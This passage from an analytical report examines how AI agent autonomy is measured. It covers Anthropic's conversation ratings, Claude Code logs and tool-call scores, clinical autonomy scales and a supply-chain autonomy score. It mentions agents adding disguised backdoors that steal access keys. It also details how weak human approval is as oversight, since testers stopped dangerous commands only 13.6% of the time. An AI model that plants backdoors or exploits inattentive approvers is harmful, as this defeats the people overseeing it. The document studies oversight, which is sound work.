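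Approvals are particularly easy to overrate because people may give them as a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends checking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. A tester can also insert proposals with serious errors, while blocking them from taking effect, to see whether the reviewer notices. These checks would help show whether a level 4 agent really has an approver.

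### Levels for each task and action

No single level fits a system like the hospital one that Arora and colleagues describe, which needs approval for some actions and not for others. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, proposed a scale in November that classifies each pair of task and action within the workflow where staff use it:

- **A0:** The system provides information.
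- **A1:** It gives advice.
- **A2:** It prepares an action, such as an order for a test, and a person must authorise it in that particular case.
- **A3:** It carries out actions within set limits, without a new authorisation for each case.
- **A4:** It manages care autonomously and adapts as it goes.

The level depends mainly on whether the system has the authority to execute the action and whether a person must authorise it in each case. Liu and Liu describe other features alongside the level, including how far the system influences the decision and how long its authority lasts. They would also let a hospital downgrade or suspend a single action when the conditions that justified it no longer hold.

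The "automation scope of practice" has been adapted to record what a system may do. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes how a hospital divides its workflow into small tasks and gives each a tier, based on factors such as clinical risk and how easily someone can check the result. Drafting documents falls in a low-risk tier, for example, while decisions that could cause irreversible harm stay with the physician.

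Other clinical researchers have also tried to avoid a single label. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting four dimensions: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow can proceed without input, and who holds authority. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* instead uses a single scale, and at level 3 the AI moves from giving advice to carrying out delegated actions.

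Liu and Liu's scale is more precise than the five user roles about where a person must step in, but it does not measure discretion over methods. A system that renews a prescription whenever a fixed list of conditions is met could be at A3 because no doctor authorises each renewal, even though the system would have nothing to decide. The scale's reliability is also unknown. Liu and Liu illustrate it with existing systems and hypothetical cases, and call for independent tests of whether raters agree.

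### Placing the ledger task

The table below places several versions of the ledger task on the five levels and gives the choices left to the agent in bits.

| Instruction | How the owner and the agent work | Level | Discretion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loose | The owner chooses every step and calls on the agent to help | 1 | 0 bits |
| Loose | The owner gets the bank statement and chooses the next step after the comparison; the agent collects the other two records | 2 | 3 bits |
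| Loose | The agent asks which method to use for each record and decides the rest | 3 | 4.58 bits |
| Loose | The agent decides everything but needs approval to correct the ledger | 4 | 7.58 bits |
| Loose | The agent decides everything and the owner can only watch | 5 | 7.58 bits |
| Scripted | The agent follows the script but needs approval to correct the ledger | 4 | 0 bits |
| Scripted | The agent follows the script and the owner can only watch | 5 | 0 bits |

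Under the loose instruction, the level rises with discretion until level 4. But replacing that instruction with the script removes all the agent's choices without changing the level, so the scale fails the known-groups test for delegated discretion.

None of the five roles describes the owner in the last row, who plans the task thoroughly by writing a script and then leaves. A rater might choose level 1 because the owner has done all the planning, which is typical of that level, and Feng and colleagues' descriptions allow this reading. However, a level 1 user also has to call on the agent or approve its actions throughout the work, and this owner does neither.

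An assisted evaluation could even give the script the higher level. Suppose a weak agent needs the owner's advice to succeed with the loose instruction but succeeds alone with the script. The evaluation would put the agent at level 3 with the loose instruction and level 5 with the script, because help that the owner writes into the instruction does not count as involvement.

Classifying each action separately, as Liu and Liu do, would at least show which actions the approval applies to. In the level 4 versions, collecting the records would be at A3 and correcting the ledger at A2. But these classifications are the same for the loose instruction and the script. To capture the difference, a rater would have to record who chose the methods, the order and the next steps, including any choices the owner made before the agent started.

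## Rating how much users leave for Claude to decide

A rater can also ignore the user's role and directly judge how much the user left for the AI to decide. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) had Claude judge this for about two million records of its own use.

Their definition of AI autonomy as delegated decision-making is close to granted discretion. The scale runs from 1 to 5, and a June report by Anthropic (2026) labels the ends "none" and "extreme". The full prompt is in an online appendix to the published data. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* describes the same variable as "Degree of AI autonomy in task completion", which sounds more like exercised discretion. The two descriptions would lead to different ratings when the user lets Claude decide but Claude asks about every choice.

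### The sample and the validation

Half the records are conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and half come from Anthropic's API, which developers' programs use to send requests to Claude. Appel and colleagues drew both samples at random from the week of 13 to 20 November 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered questions about each record, including how much autonomy Claude had, how long the task would take a person, and whether Claude succeeded.

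The rater gets whole conversations from Claude.ai but only single prompts with their responses from the API, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, because the API data doesn't link one request to the next.

For privacy reasons, the researchers could not check the ratings by reading a sample of conversations. For Claude.ai, they compared Claude's ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts that users had given Anthropic permission to read by sending feedback. People who send feedback are probably more pleased or annoyed than most users. For the API, they used a mix of internal and synthetic data. They acknowledge that neither source fully represents real use.

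Claude rated autonomy substantially better when it wrote out its reasoning before choosing a number. The researchers kept this step for only three of the nine new classifiers, autonomy and two time estimates, because only those improved enough. They claim "directional accuracy" for all nine, so a higher autonomy score should generally mean more autonomy, even if individual scores differ from a person's.

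They do not report a kappa, correlation or percentage agreement for autonomy, or how many transcripts the validation used. Because the comparison involved only one researcher, it also cannot show whether two people would agree with each other.

Appel and colleagues checked two of their other measures against outside data. Claude's time estimates correlate with the time spent on software tasks, and its estimates of the education needed to understand a prompt correlate with the education of workers in the matching occupations. Appel and colleagues report no such check for their autonomy measure. Researchers could check it by asking users, right after a conversation, how much they had meant to leave for Claude to decide.

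### Language models as raters

Only a model-based classifier could realistically rate two million records. It applies the same prompt to each one, and nobody has to read private conversations. The large sample also makes the average precise. Even if the ratings were as spread out as the scale allows, the 95% margin of error for a million conversations would be about 0.004 points.

A large sample does not remove bias. *Emergence World* (2026), which tested agents in simulated societies, found that a model-based classifier systematically over-counted deception. It labelled some true statements about thefts and arson as fabricated, and more data would have produced more of these errors. An autonomy classifier might similarly mistake a long answer for one that involved many decisions. Comparisons between groups would still hold if it rated every conversation half a point too high, but not if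 it did so only for some kinds of conversation.

Accuracy also depends on how concrete the label is. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), a model labelled whether a message used each of six persuasion techniques, and human annotators judged the label correct in 87.3% of 600 checks. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) had a model judge whether conversations completed the user's task, but the model agreed poorly with two annotators (kappas of 0.29 and 0.12). Many conversations the model labelled incomplete had no concrete task, such as those where the user only said "Hi".

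Autonomy ratings probably have a similar problem. In Anthropic's June data, the most common output of a chat was an explanation. The classifier has to assign a number even when someone asks why the sky is blue, though it is hard to say how much decision-making that question delegates.

Even when agreement is poor, agreement figures are useful because readers can use them to correct a classifier's results. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) compared a classifier's labels with researchers' hand labels for 194 conversations. Only 35% of the conversations the classifier labelled "expressing" belonged in that class, but it found 78% of the conversations that belonged there. The true share in that sample was therefore about 0.35/0.78, or 45%, of the share the classifier reported. Readers can't make a similar correction to an average autonomy rating without knowing how it differs from human ratings.

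Worked examples could make the scale more precise. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI can disempower users, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made up examples and asked a researcher to rate each from "none" to "severe" until it judged the boundaries clear enough. The same method could define the difference between a 3 and a 4 for autonomy.

Claude is also rating its own conversations. If it tends to overlook a certain kind of choice while working, it may also overlook it when rating. A model from another company would provide a more independent check.

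### Automation and autonomy

Anthropic separately classifies how people work with Claude. In a "directive" conversation, the user assigns a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth. Directive use made up 64% of the API records and 32% of the Claude.ai conversations. The API records still scored lower on autonomy, which suggests that the autonomy score is not just a measure of automation.

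Many API requests are probably highly automated but leave Claude little to decide, like Anthropic's French translation example. For instance, some developers use Claude to sort emails into predefined labels, which needs no conversation and allows few choices.

The June data fit the example too. Translations had some of the lowest autonomy ratings, along with calculations and short answers to questions, while websites, games and presentations had some of the highest. Slator's *New Anthropic Economic Index Translation Data 2026* (2026) reports that autonomy stays low even where translation is automated.

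This order is good evidence that the rating reflects latitude, but length could explain some of the order. Across types of output, average autonomy had a correlation of 0.68 with the typical amount of text processed and generated. Building a website involves more decisions than translating a paragraph, and also more text. Rating translations of whole books would help separate the effects of latitude and length, because they are long but must stay close to the original.

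Part of the gap between the API and Claude.ai may also arise because Claude rates API calls separately, even when they belong to the same task. In its March report, Anthropic explains that its coding agent, Claude Code, splits work into smaller API calls, which the classifiers label as distinct tasks. A user might let the agent design an entire program, yet one call might only ask it to rename a variable. When Anthropic rated whole Claude Code sessions in June, they scored higher than chats. The low API score therefore does not show that developers delegate little over a whole task.

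### Unlike tasks with the same score

The average rating on Claude.ai was 3.4. Appel and colleagues also compared two groups of requests, which differed in almost everything except autonomy.

| Average or share | All of Claude.ai | Software development | Personal life management |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time for a person working alone | 3.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Education needed to understand the prompt | 12.2 years | 13.8 years | 9.1 years |
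| Work use | 46% | 64% | 17% |
| Success | 67% | 61% | 78% |
| AI autonomy | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Software requests were harder and Claude succeeded at them less often, yet the autonomy scores were equal. This is partly reassuring because it means the autonomy rating does not simply measure difficulty or success.

However, an average of 3.5 can describe very different sets of conversations. Half could score 3 and half 4, or half could score 2 and half 5. Both groups of conversations are also broad. Software development, for example, includes both fixing a typing error and building an app. Claude may also pick the middle of the scale when it is unsure, as human raters often do, but the clear differences between types of output in June suggest that this is not the whole explanation.

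Two requests can also get the same rating but leave different decisions to Claude. Suppose one person asks for a week of cheap dinners and another asks Claude to find out why a program crashes. Both might reasonably score 3 or 4. The dinner request mostly grants method discretion, because Claude can choose almost any dishes. The order in which it thinks of them hardly matters, and it is unlikely to discover anything that changes the plan. The crash request mostly grants ordering and adaptation discretion, because Claude decides where to look first and what to try after each failure, although there may be only one correct repair.

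A separate question for each of the three kinds of discretion would show the difference and might also be easier to answer. Appel and colleagues found that a simple classifier sometimes matched human ratings better than a complex one, for example on task success.

### Differences between countries

Anthropic measures a country's use of Claude by dividing its share of all use by its share of the world's working-age population. Users in countries with higher use by this measure gave Claude less autonomy on average. They also used it in less automated ways, so automation and autonomy moved in the same direction across countries, unlike in the comparison with the API. Across US states, the relationship between use and autonomy was not statistically significant.

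Anthropic interprets the result to mean that people in richer countries treat Claude more as a collaborator. But the comparison of autonomy ratings between countries does not adjust for what people ask Claude to do. Coursework is more common in poorer countries, and it may typically get a different autonomy rating from other requests. The classifier may also rate requests differently depending on their language. A validation sample for each country would help separate real differences in delegation from rating errors.

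### Later reports in 2026

The March report covers a week in February. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, average autonomy on Claude.ai rose from 3.38 in November to 3.41 in February. The increase is statistically significant but tiny. The average would rise by the same amount if three in every hundred conversations scored one point higher.

A change in what people used Claude for could account for the rise in the average. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. If personal conversations scored 0.43 points higher than coursework on average, this shift would raise the overall average by 0.03, even if nobody delegated more on any given kind of task.

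Anthropic lists the rise in autonomy alongside signs that tasks had become less complex. But in November, Claude.ai users gave Claude slightly more autonomy on more complex tasks, so a rise in average autonomy is, by itself, weak evidence of a change in complexity. Collaborative use also increased slightly between November and February, so autonomy can rise without more automation.

The ratings in the June report, the latest edition, are not directly comparable with the earlier averages because the method changed. Anthropic now samples conversations continuously instead of for one week at a time, and a new classifier labels what each conversation produces. The report also combines chats with sessions in Cowork, a product for long agentic tasks, and compares this combined group with Claude Code.

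Claude Code scored higher for 26 of 31 types of output, and 0.37 points higher on average. About a third of this gap arose because people produce different things with Claude Code, and the other two thirds, about 0.25 points, because they delegated more on the same tasks. People also use Anthropic's most capable models more often in Claude Code, but the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations with the mid-range model Sonnet. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

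Among conversations that produced a blog post, the median had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork but only one human prompt in Claude Code. The number of rounds measures automation, not how much the user left for Claude to decide, since a single prompt may contain a detailed outline. If the classifier treats a short exchange as a sign of delegation, some of the gap in scores is an error. But it cannot be relying on length alone, because API records contain only one exchange each and still scored low.

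### Rating the ledger task

The ratings below are invented, but they show how a careful rater might apply the scale to the bookkeeping task.

| What the instruction leaves open | Plan count | Autonomy rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (scripted) | 0 bits | 1 |
| Next steps only | 2 bits | 2 |
| Order only | 2.58 bits | 2 |
| Methods only | 3 bits | 2 |
| Methods, order and next steps (loose) | 7.58 bits | 4 |

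The loose instruction gets a 4 because the owner specifies the goal and the records but not how to do the job. Someone who asks for a website without giving any details leaves more to Claude. The scripted instruction should get a 1, though a less careful rater might choose 2 because finding a bookkeeping error sounds difficult.

On these ratings, the scale passes the basic known-groups test, which the code score and the five user roles fail. All three partly open instructions score 2, so the scale does not distinguish them, but separate ratings for methods, order and next steps would distinguish them.

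Anyone could run the test by having Claude rate transcripts of both versions several times, using the prompt in Anthropic's appendix. An instruction that explains every option but leaves the choices to the agent should also score near 4.

Anthropic describes the rating in two ways. Rating transcripts in which the agent has a loose instruction but consults the owner throughout would show which description fits. A 4 would suggest that the rating measures the decisions the owner delegated, and a 2 would suggest that it measures the decisions Claude made.

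## Evidence from Claude Code sessions and tool calls

A log of an agent's work shows when the agent started, when it stopped and whether anyone stepped in, without a rater having to judge. In its February study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic used such facts to estimate how independently agents work. The study uses whole sessions from Claude Code, but people use that product overwhelmingly for software. It also uses individual tool calls from thousands of API customers, whose agents do many kinds of work.

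Autonomy in this study means independence from human direction and oversight, which is broader than delegated discretion. Four indicators come from Claude Code:

| Indicator | What it counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time per turn | Time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts | Median of about 45 seconds |
| Automatic approval | Share of sessions in which Claude acts without asking permission | About 20% for new users, over 40% for experienced ones |
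| Interruptions | Share of turns in which the user stops Claude while it is working | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
| Questions | How often Claude stops to ask for clarification | More than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest |

### How long a turn lasts

The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat from mid-January.

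Anthropic concentrates on these turns because they reflect the most ambitious uses, but the 99.9th percentile can change even if nobody delegates differently. Suppose heavy users account for 1% of all turns, a tenth of their turns last more than 45 minutes, and nobody else's do. Then 0.1% of all turns exceed 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If everyone else's use doubles, the heavy users' share falls to about 0.5%, only 0.05% of turns exceed 45 minutes, and the 99.9th percentile drops.

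A similar effect may explain the decline, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic also suggests that people returned from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work after the holidays, which could be a real drop in discretion.

A faster model finishes its turn sooner, even though it decides just as much. Fast Mode for Claude Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times as fast, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating text would take 18 minutes. Subagents, which are helpers an agent starts to do several pieces of work at once, also shorten turns.

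*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) shows how much session length can vary between models. All its coding agents had the same two-hour limit, and those running in Claude Code started from the same one-line prompt, which told them to follow a file of instructions. Median session length was between 3 and 12 minutes for most models, but 29 minutes for DeepSeek V4. Longer sessions were not associated with greater improvement, as the rank correlation between the two was −0.22.

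Some of a turn is spent waiting. The University of Washington's *SyFI Trace Atlas*, which calculates response times from agents' logs, includes the time an agent waits for its tools and excludes the time it then waits for the human. Under that rule, slow software tests lengthen the response time and make an agent look more independent.

Counting actions instead of minutes removes the effect of speed. In its June study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that a typical session has about four turns, and that Claude takes about ten actions per prompt on average. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the decisions about what to do. The agreement between the two measures is some evidence of convergent validity, because the action counts come from the structure of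 the session and the decision shares come from a classifier's reading of its content.

In the same study, prompts from users whom the classifier rated as novices led to about five actions, and prompts from experts led to about 12. One sign of expertise was how precisely users framed their directions. Precise directions can therefore produce longer runs while leaving the agent fewer choices, so a long run does not necessarily mean that the agent had more latitude.

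Later figures from outside the company show a similar mix of short and very long turns. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the September version of the data, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code logs and measures of software output, reports that the top 0.1% of agents run for more than an hour. These samples cover different people, so the higher figures do not show that the longest turns have grown since February.

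### Automatic approval and interruptions

At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions.

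People who trust an agent enough to stop approving its actions also interrupt it more. With approval turned off, they can only step in while the agent is working, whereas a user who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens and has little need to interrupt. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise, from checking each action to monitoring the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

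A rough calculation shows how much of the rise this change could explain. Suppose the interruption rate depends only on whether approval is manual (*m*) or automatic (*a*), and sessions of both kinds have equally many turns:

0.8*m* + 0.2*a* = 5%

0.6*m* + 0.4*a* = 9%

The solution is *m* = 1% and *a* = 21%, so the switch to automatic approval would explain the whole rise only if it made people interrupt 21 times as often. That seems like a lot, so experienced users probably have other reasons to interrupt. For example, Anthropic mentions that they may take on harder tasks.

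The approval figures may also reflect differences between users rather than changes in each user's behaviour. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been willing from the start to let an agent work without approving each action.

Others turn approval off because it is tedious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of permission requests and that over time people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. By August the approval rate was 97%, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese news article on the company's figures. Users rejected plans much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude submitted for approval.

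The article also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who did coding tasks. Halfway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with one for an obviously dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after they had seen more than 50 requests. Manual approval may therefore add little human control to a session.

The meaning of "automatic approval" has also changed. In auto mode, a classifier checks commands instead of the user, and it stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on three of its subscription plans would use auto mode by default from 14 August. Since then, a high rate of automatic approval could simply mean that most people keep the default.

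Researchers could also use the change to study how much the product itself affects turn length and interruptions. Users who had already set their own default kept it, so they can be compared with everyone else before and after 14 August. The two groups probably differ in other ways, but a sudden shift in only one of them would be evidence of the product's effect.

An agent may go uninterrupted because nobody is paying attention to it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that these agents still spend more time waiting for human input than working. An employee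 running several agents may leave one alone because another needs an answer.

Counting interruptions also misses most of users' steering. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back after about 46% of them, for example with a correction or a report that something had failed. Not every interruption is about the agent's decisions, either. In the February study, 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because users had received enough help to continue alone. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

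### The agent's own questions

Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap grew as tasks became more complex. Anthropic describes this as Claude limiting its own autonomy, because it could have continued without asking. In a footnote, Anthropic adds that stopping to ask is a form of agency. The agent exercises discretion in choosing which of its granted decisions to hand back.

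The reasons for stopping were varied:

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
| --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords, tokens or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

When the agent stops to ask for a password, it isn't handing the user a decision about how to do the task. In 59% of stops it clearly is, because it stops to offer a choice, clarify a request or get approval. Counting all stops would therefore exaggerate how often the agent gave up discretion.

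Baumann and colleagues found instead that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. They were surprised that this rate was so much lower than in the February study. They may have defined a question more narrowly, since the list above includes requests for test results and access. Their users were also early adopters who work in public, and their sessions were mostly more recent.

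Product design affects how often an agent asks questions. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* describes how Claude Code's developers first told the model to write its questions in a special text format, but it did not do so reliably. They then built a separate tool for asking questions. A change like this can alter the number of recorded questions even if the model is unsure just as often.

In *Claude Code*, Alders (2026) describes a release on 1 July that let the agent continue if the user had not answered its question within 60 seconds. Suppose an agent asks a question ten minutes into a job and gets no answer. Without the timer, the log would show a ten-minute turn that ended with a question. With it, the agent could work for another twenty minutes, and the log could show a single turn of about half an hour. The user's instruction is the same in both cases, but with the timer, the agent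 makes a decision it had tried to hand back to the user.

An agent that asks the user a question and gets an answer may still have a lot of influence over the decision. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis where several choices had more than one reasonable answer. The researchers randomly assigned the option that the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Someone reading the log of a session like this could credit the analyst with a decision that the agent had largely made. This is the gap between formal and real authority. It weakens the most common type of stop, in which the agent offers a choice between approaches, as evidence of human control, because the agent can also recommend one.

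### Scores for single tool calls

Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 randomly selected API tool calls for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. A low autonomy score means the agent appears to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score means it appears to be operating independently. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and a score of 10 means it could cause substantial harm. The researchers then clustered similar calls and averaged the scores in each cluster.

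| What the agent was doing | Autonomy | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security tests that imitate credential theft | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Adding disguised backdoors that steal access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Watching e-mail and alerting staff to urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Responding to fire emergencies | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
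| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Autonomy and risk differ. An agent that moves chemicals as instructed does risky work but has little to decide, and one that sends e-mail alerts is nearly harmless even if nobody supervises it. Some of the risk may not be real, because the researchers could not tell whether an agent's trades went through, and they believe many of the apparent data thefts were tests.

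Claude assigned the autonomy scores using its general judgement rather than fixed criteria, so that it could account for circumstances the researchers had not anticipated. The researchers therefore recommend using the scores only to compare actions. A score of 8 does not mean twice as much autonomy as a score of 4, and there is no way to tell whether a 5 is high in absolute terms. The scale is looser than the 1-to-5 rating of conversations and, like that rating, relies on a single model's judgement.

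Comparing scores can also mislead, because they mix independence from instructions with independence from supervision. Trading cryptocurrency and watching for urgent e-mail score almost the same, but a trading agent may choose what to buy, when and for how much, while an alerting agent may only apply a list of rules.

Claude saw each call with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the conversation up to that point, so it could often check an action against the user's request. But each score covers a single call and cannot show whether a series of modest choices added up to a major one. An agent that picks a supplier, then a product and then a quantity may never make a call that looks very autonomous, even though it has planned the whole purchase.

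Claude also judged that a human was involved in 73% of calls and that the agent had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, in 80%. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

The true figure for human involvement is lower than the reported 73%. In the researchers' manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human, but it sometimes found one where there was none. For instance, an agent that moderates a forum processes messages from people who are not directing it, and Claude could count them as involved. If a tenth of the calls in the 73% had no human involved, the true figure would be about 66%. Anthropic's footnote attaches this warning to the 80% figure for safeguards, although safeguards such as restricted permissions do not require a human.

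These errors could also affect comparisons. Claude detected a human in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may do more of the complex work. Both explanations are plausible, but the real gap is smaller than 20 percentage points if simple jobs such as moderation produce most of the false detections.

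### Could models handle more autonomy?

Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The 99.9th percentile of turn length was about 42 minutes. Anthropic compares this with an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

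The study warns that these figures are not directly comparable. METR's five hours is how long a person would need, while the 42 minutes is how long Claude ran. METR also tests models without human interaction or real consequences, whereas Claude Code stops to ask for feedback and users interrupt it. A footnote says the researchers do not try to reason across the two metrics, but the main text still says that together they suggest models receive less latitude than they can handle.

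Whether there is a gap between METR's five-hour estimate and Claude's 42-minute turns depends on how fast Claude works. At twice human speed, a 42-minute turn covers 84 minutes of human work, which leaves a large gap. The gap disappears at about seven times human speed, when the turn covers about five hours of human work. Baumann and colleagues give more recent figures of 12 hours for METR's estimate and 55 minutes for the longest turns. With those figures, the gap would disappear at about 13 times human speed.

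A fairer comparison would express both in human time. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate, from transcripts of real work, how long the work would take a person without AI. On average, the model's estimates were within a factor of two to three of 34 human estimates, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. Errors that large would matter for a single session, but a sevenfold gap across thousands of sessions would often still be detectable. Applying this method to the longest Claude Code turns would show whether they really fall short of METR's estimate.

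Even when measured in human time, a shorter turn doesn't necessarily mean that the user restricted the agent. Someone who wants one line of code changed may place no limits on the agent and still get the result in 20 seconds. A 50% success rate is also a poor guide to what a model can "handle", because few people would trust it with a payroll or a live website at those odds.

Anthropic also cites results from its own staff as evidence that some of Claude Code's capacity goes unused. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the same would happen if the model had improved and people had adjusted immediately, in which case no capacity would be going unused.

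The other argument is that the longest turns grew smoothly, whereas better models should have caused a jump at each release. This suggests that users were learning to trust the product or trying bigger tasks. However, the graph shows a seven-day rolling average, which spreads any jump over a week, and users may not all adopt a new model or adapt to it at once.

SWE-chat also suggests limits to what current users can safely delegate. Only 59% of the code that agents produced ended up in users' commits, the changes they saved to a project. Commits in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code introduced 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves. Baumann and colleagues conclude that autonomy is outpacing oversight, which is almost the opposite of an overhang. Their comparison does not prove that delegation caused the extra vulnerabilities,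 because people may delegate different kinds of projects from those they code themselves. An experiment that randomly gave some users' agents more latitude and compared the quality of the work would test both conclusions much better than run times can.

### Model, user and product

A central lesson of the study is that an agent's autonomy depends jointly on the model, the user and the product. Most later evidence supports this. Models take very different amounts of time under the same limits. Users with more expertise set off more actions per prompt. In Anthropic's June study, each additional level of expertise was associated with 9% more actions per prompt, after adjusting for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. A single product release can change whether an agent stops working when its question goes unanswered.

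But we cannot tell from this evidence how much each of the three contributes, or whether they affect discretion itself or only the indicators. For example, a faster model shortens turns without making fewer decisions, while a 60-second timer moves decisions from the user to the agent.

The idea of joint production also fits the discretion an agent exercises better than the discretion it is granted. The user and the product determine what the agent may decide, and replacing the model does not change those permissions. During the work, the model affects whether the agent uses that discretion or asks for guidance.

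### The ledger task in the logs

Suppose the shop's ledger agent takes 20 seconds for each of its six steps and no extra time to plan. The log would then contain something like this:

| Version of the task | Turn length | Approval | Questions | Interruptions | Granted discretion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Script | 2 minutes | Automatic | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Script, with a bank website that takes ten extra minutes | 12 minutes | Automatic | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
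| Loose instruction | 2 minutes | Automatic | 0 | 0 | 7.58 bits |
| Loose instruction, but the owner approves each step | 2 minutes plus any waits | Manual | 0 | 0 | 7.58 bits |
| Loose instruction, but the agent first asks which three methods to use | 10 seconds, then 2 minutes | Automatic | 1 | 0 | 7.58 bits |
| Loose instruction, but the owner steps in to require the bank's data connection | 10 seconds, then 2 minutes | Automatic | 0 | 1 | 7.58 bits, then 6.58 |

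The script and the loose instruction produce identical logs when nobody intervenes, so the four indicators fail the known-groups test for granted discretion. The slow website makes the turn six times as long without giving the agent any choices.

Counting the agent's questions comes closer to measuring exercised discretion. When the agent asks about the three methods, it hands back 3 of its 7.58 bits, and the log records one question. The log would also record one question if the agent asked for the bank password, so the count doesn't show how much discretion the agent handed back.

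The tool-call score has a better chance of passing, because Claude would see the owner's instruction alongside each call. Exporting the invoices should score low if the script requires it and higher if the agent chose that method. But if the shop's software sends the same script on the first of every month, with no person present, the calls might look like routine status checks, which averaged 8.0, even though the agent still has nothing to decide. A tester could check this by having Claude score the six calls twice, once with the owner sending the script and once with the software sending it.

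## A score from logs of who assigns and decides tasks

Claude Code's logs show when an agent stopped to ask a question, but not who decided that the work needed doing. In July 2026, Trumpler and colleagues published the Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment, which counts both by checking who created each task in an agent's log and whether the agent consulted anyone about it. The framework is for companies that run supply chains with AI agents and want to notice if an agent becomes more independent over time.

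Trumpler and colleagues distinguish authority, which is what an agent may decide, from autonomy, which is how independently it decides. A purchasing agent that may spend €50,000 but asks a manager about every order has a lot of authority and little autonomy. The reverse is true of an agent that may spend only €50 but never asks anyone. The distinction resembles the one between granted and exercised discretion, and the score mostly measures exercised discretion.

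### Three interactions and two rates

The unit is the task, meaning a piece of work that an agent can carry out in pursuit of a goal. A task may involve three kinds of interaction with a person, another agent or a software service:

- **Delegation:** someone hands the agent a task and expects the agent to complete it within set limits.
- **Consultation:** the agent asks for information, preferences, a check or approval before it continues.
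- **Collaboration:** the agent and someone else plan or carry out the task together.

The score uses only the first two. If *N* is the total number of executable tasks, *N*ᵢ the number that the agent generated itself and *N*c the number that required consultation, then:

Initiative Rate: *IR* = *N*ᵢ / *N*

Consultation Rate: *CR* = *N*c / *N*

Autonomy Score: *AS* = *w*₁ × *IR* + *w*₂ × (1 − *CR*)

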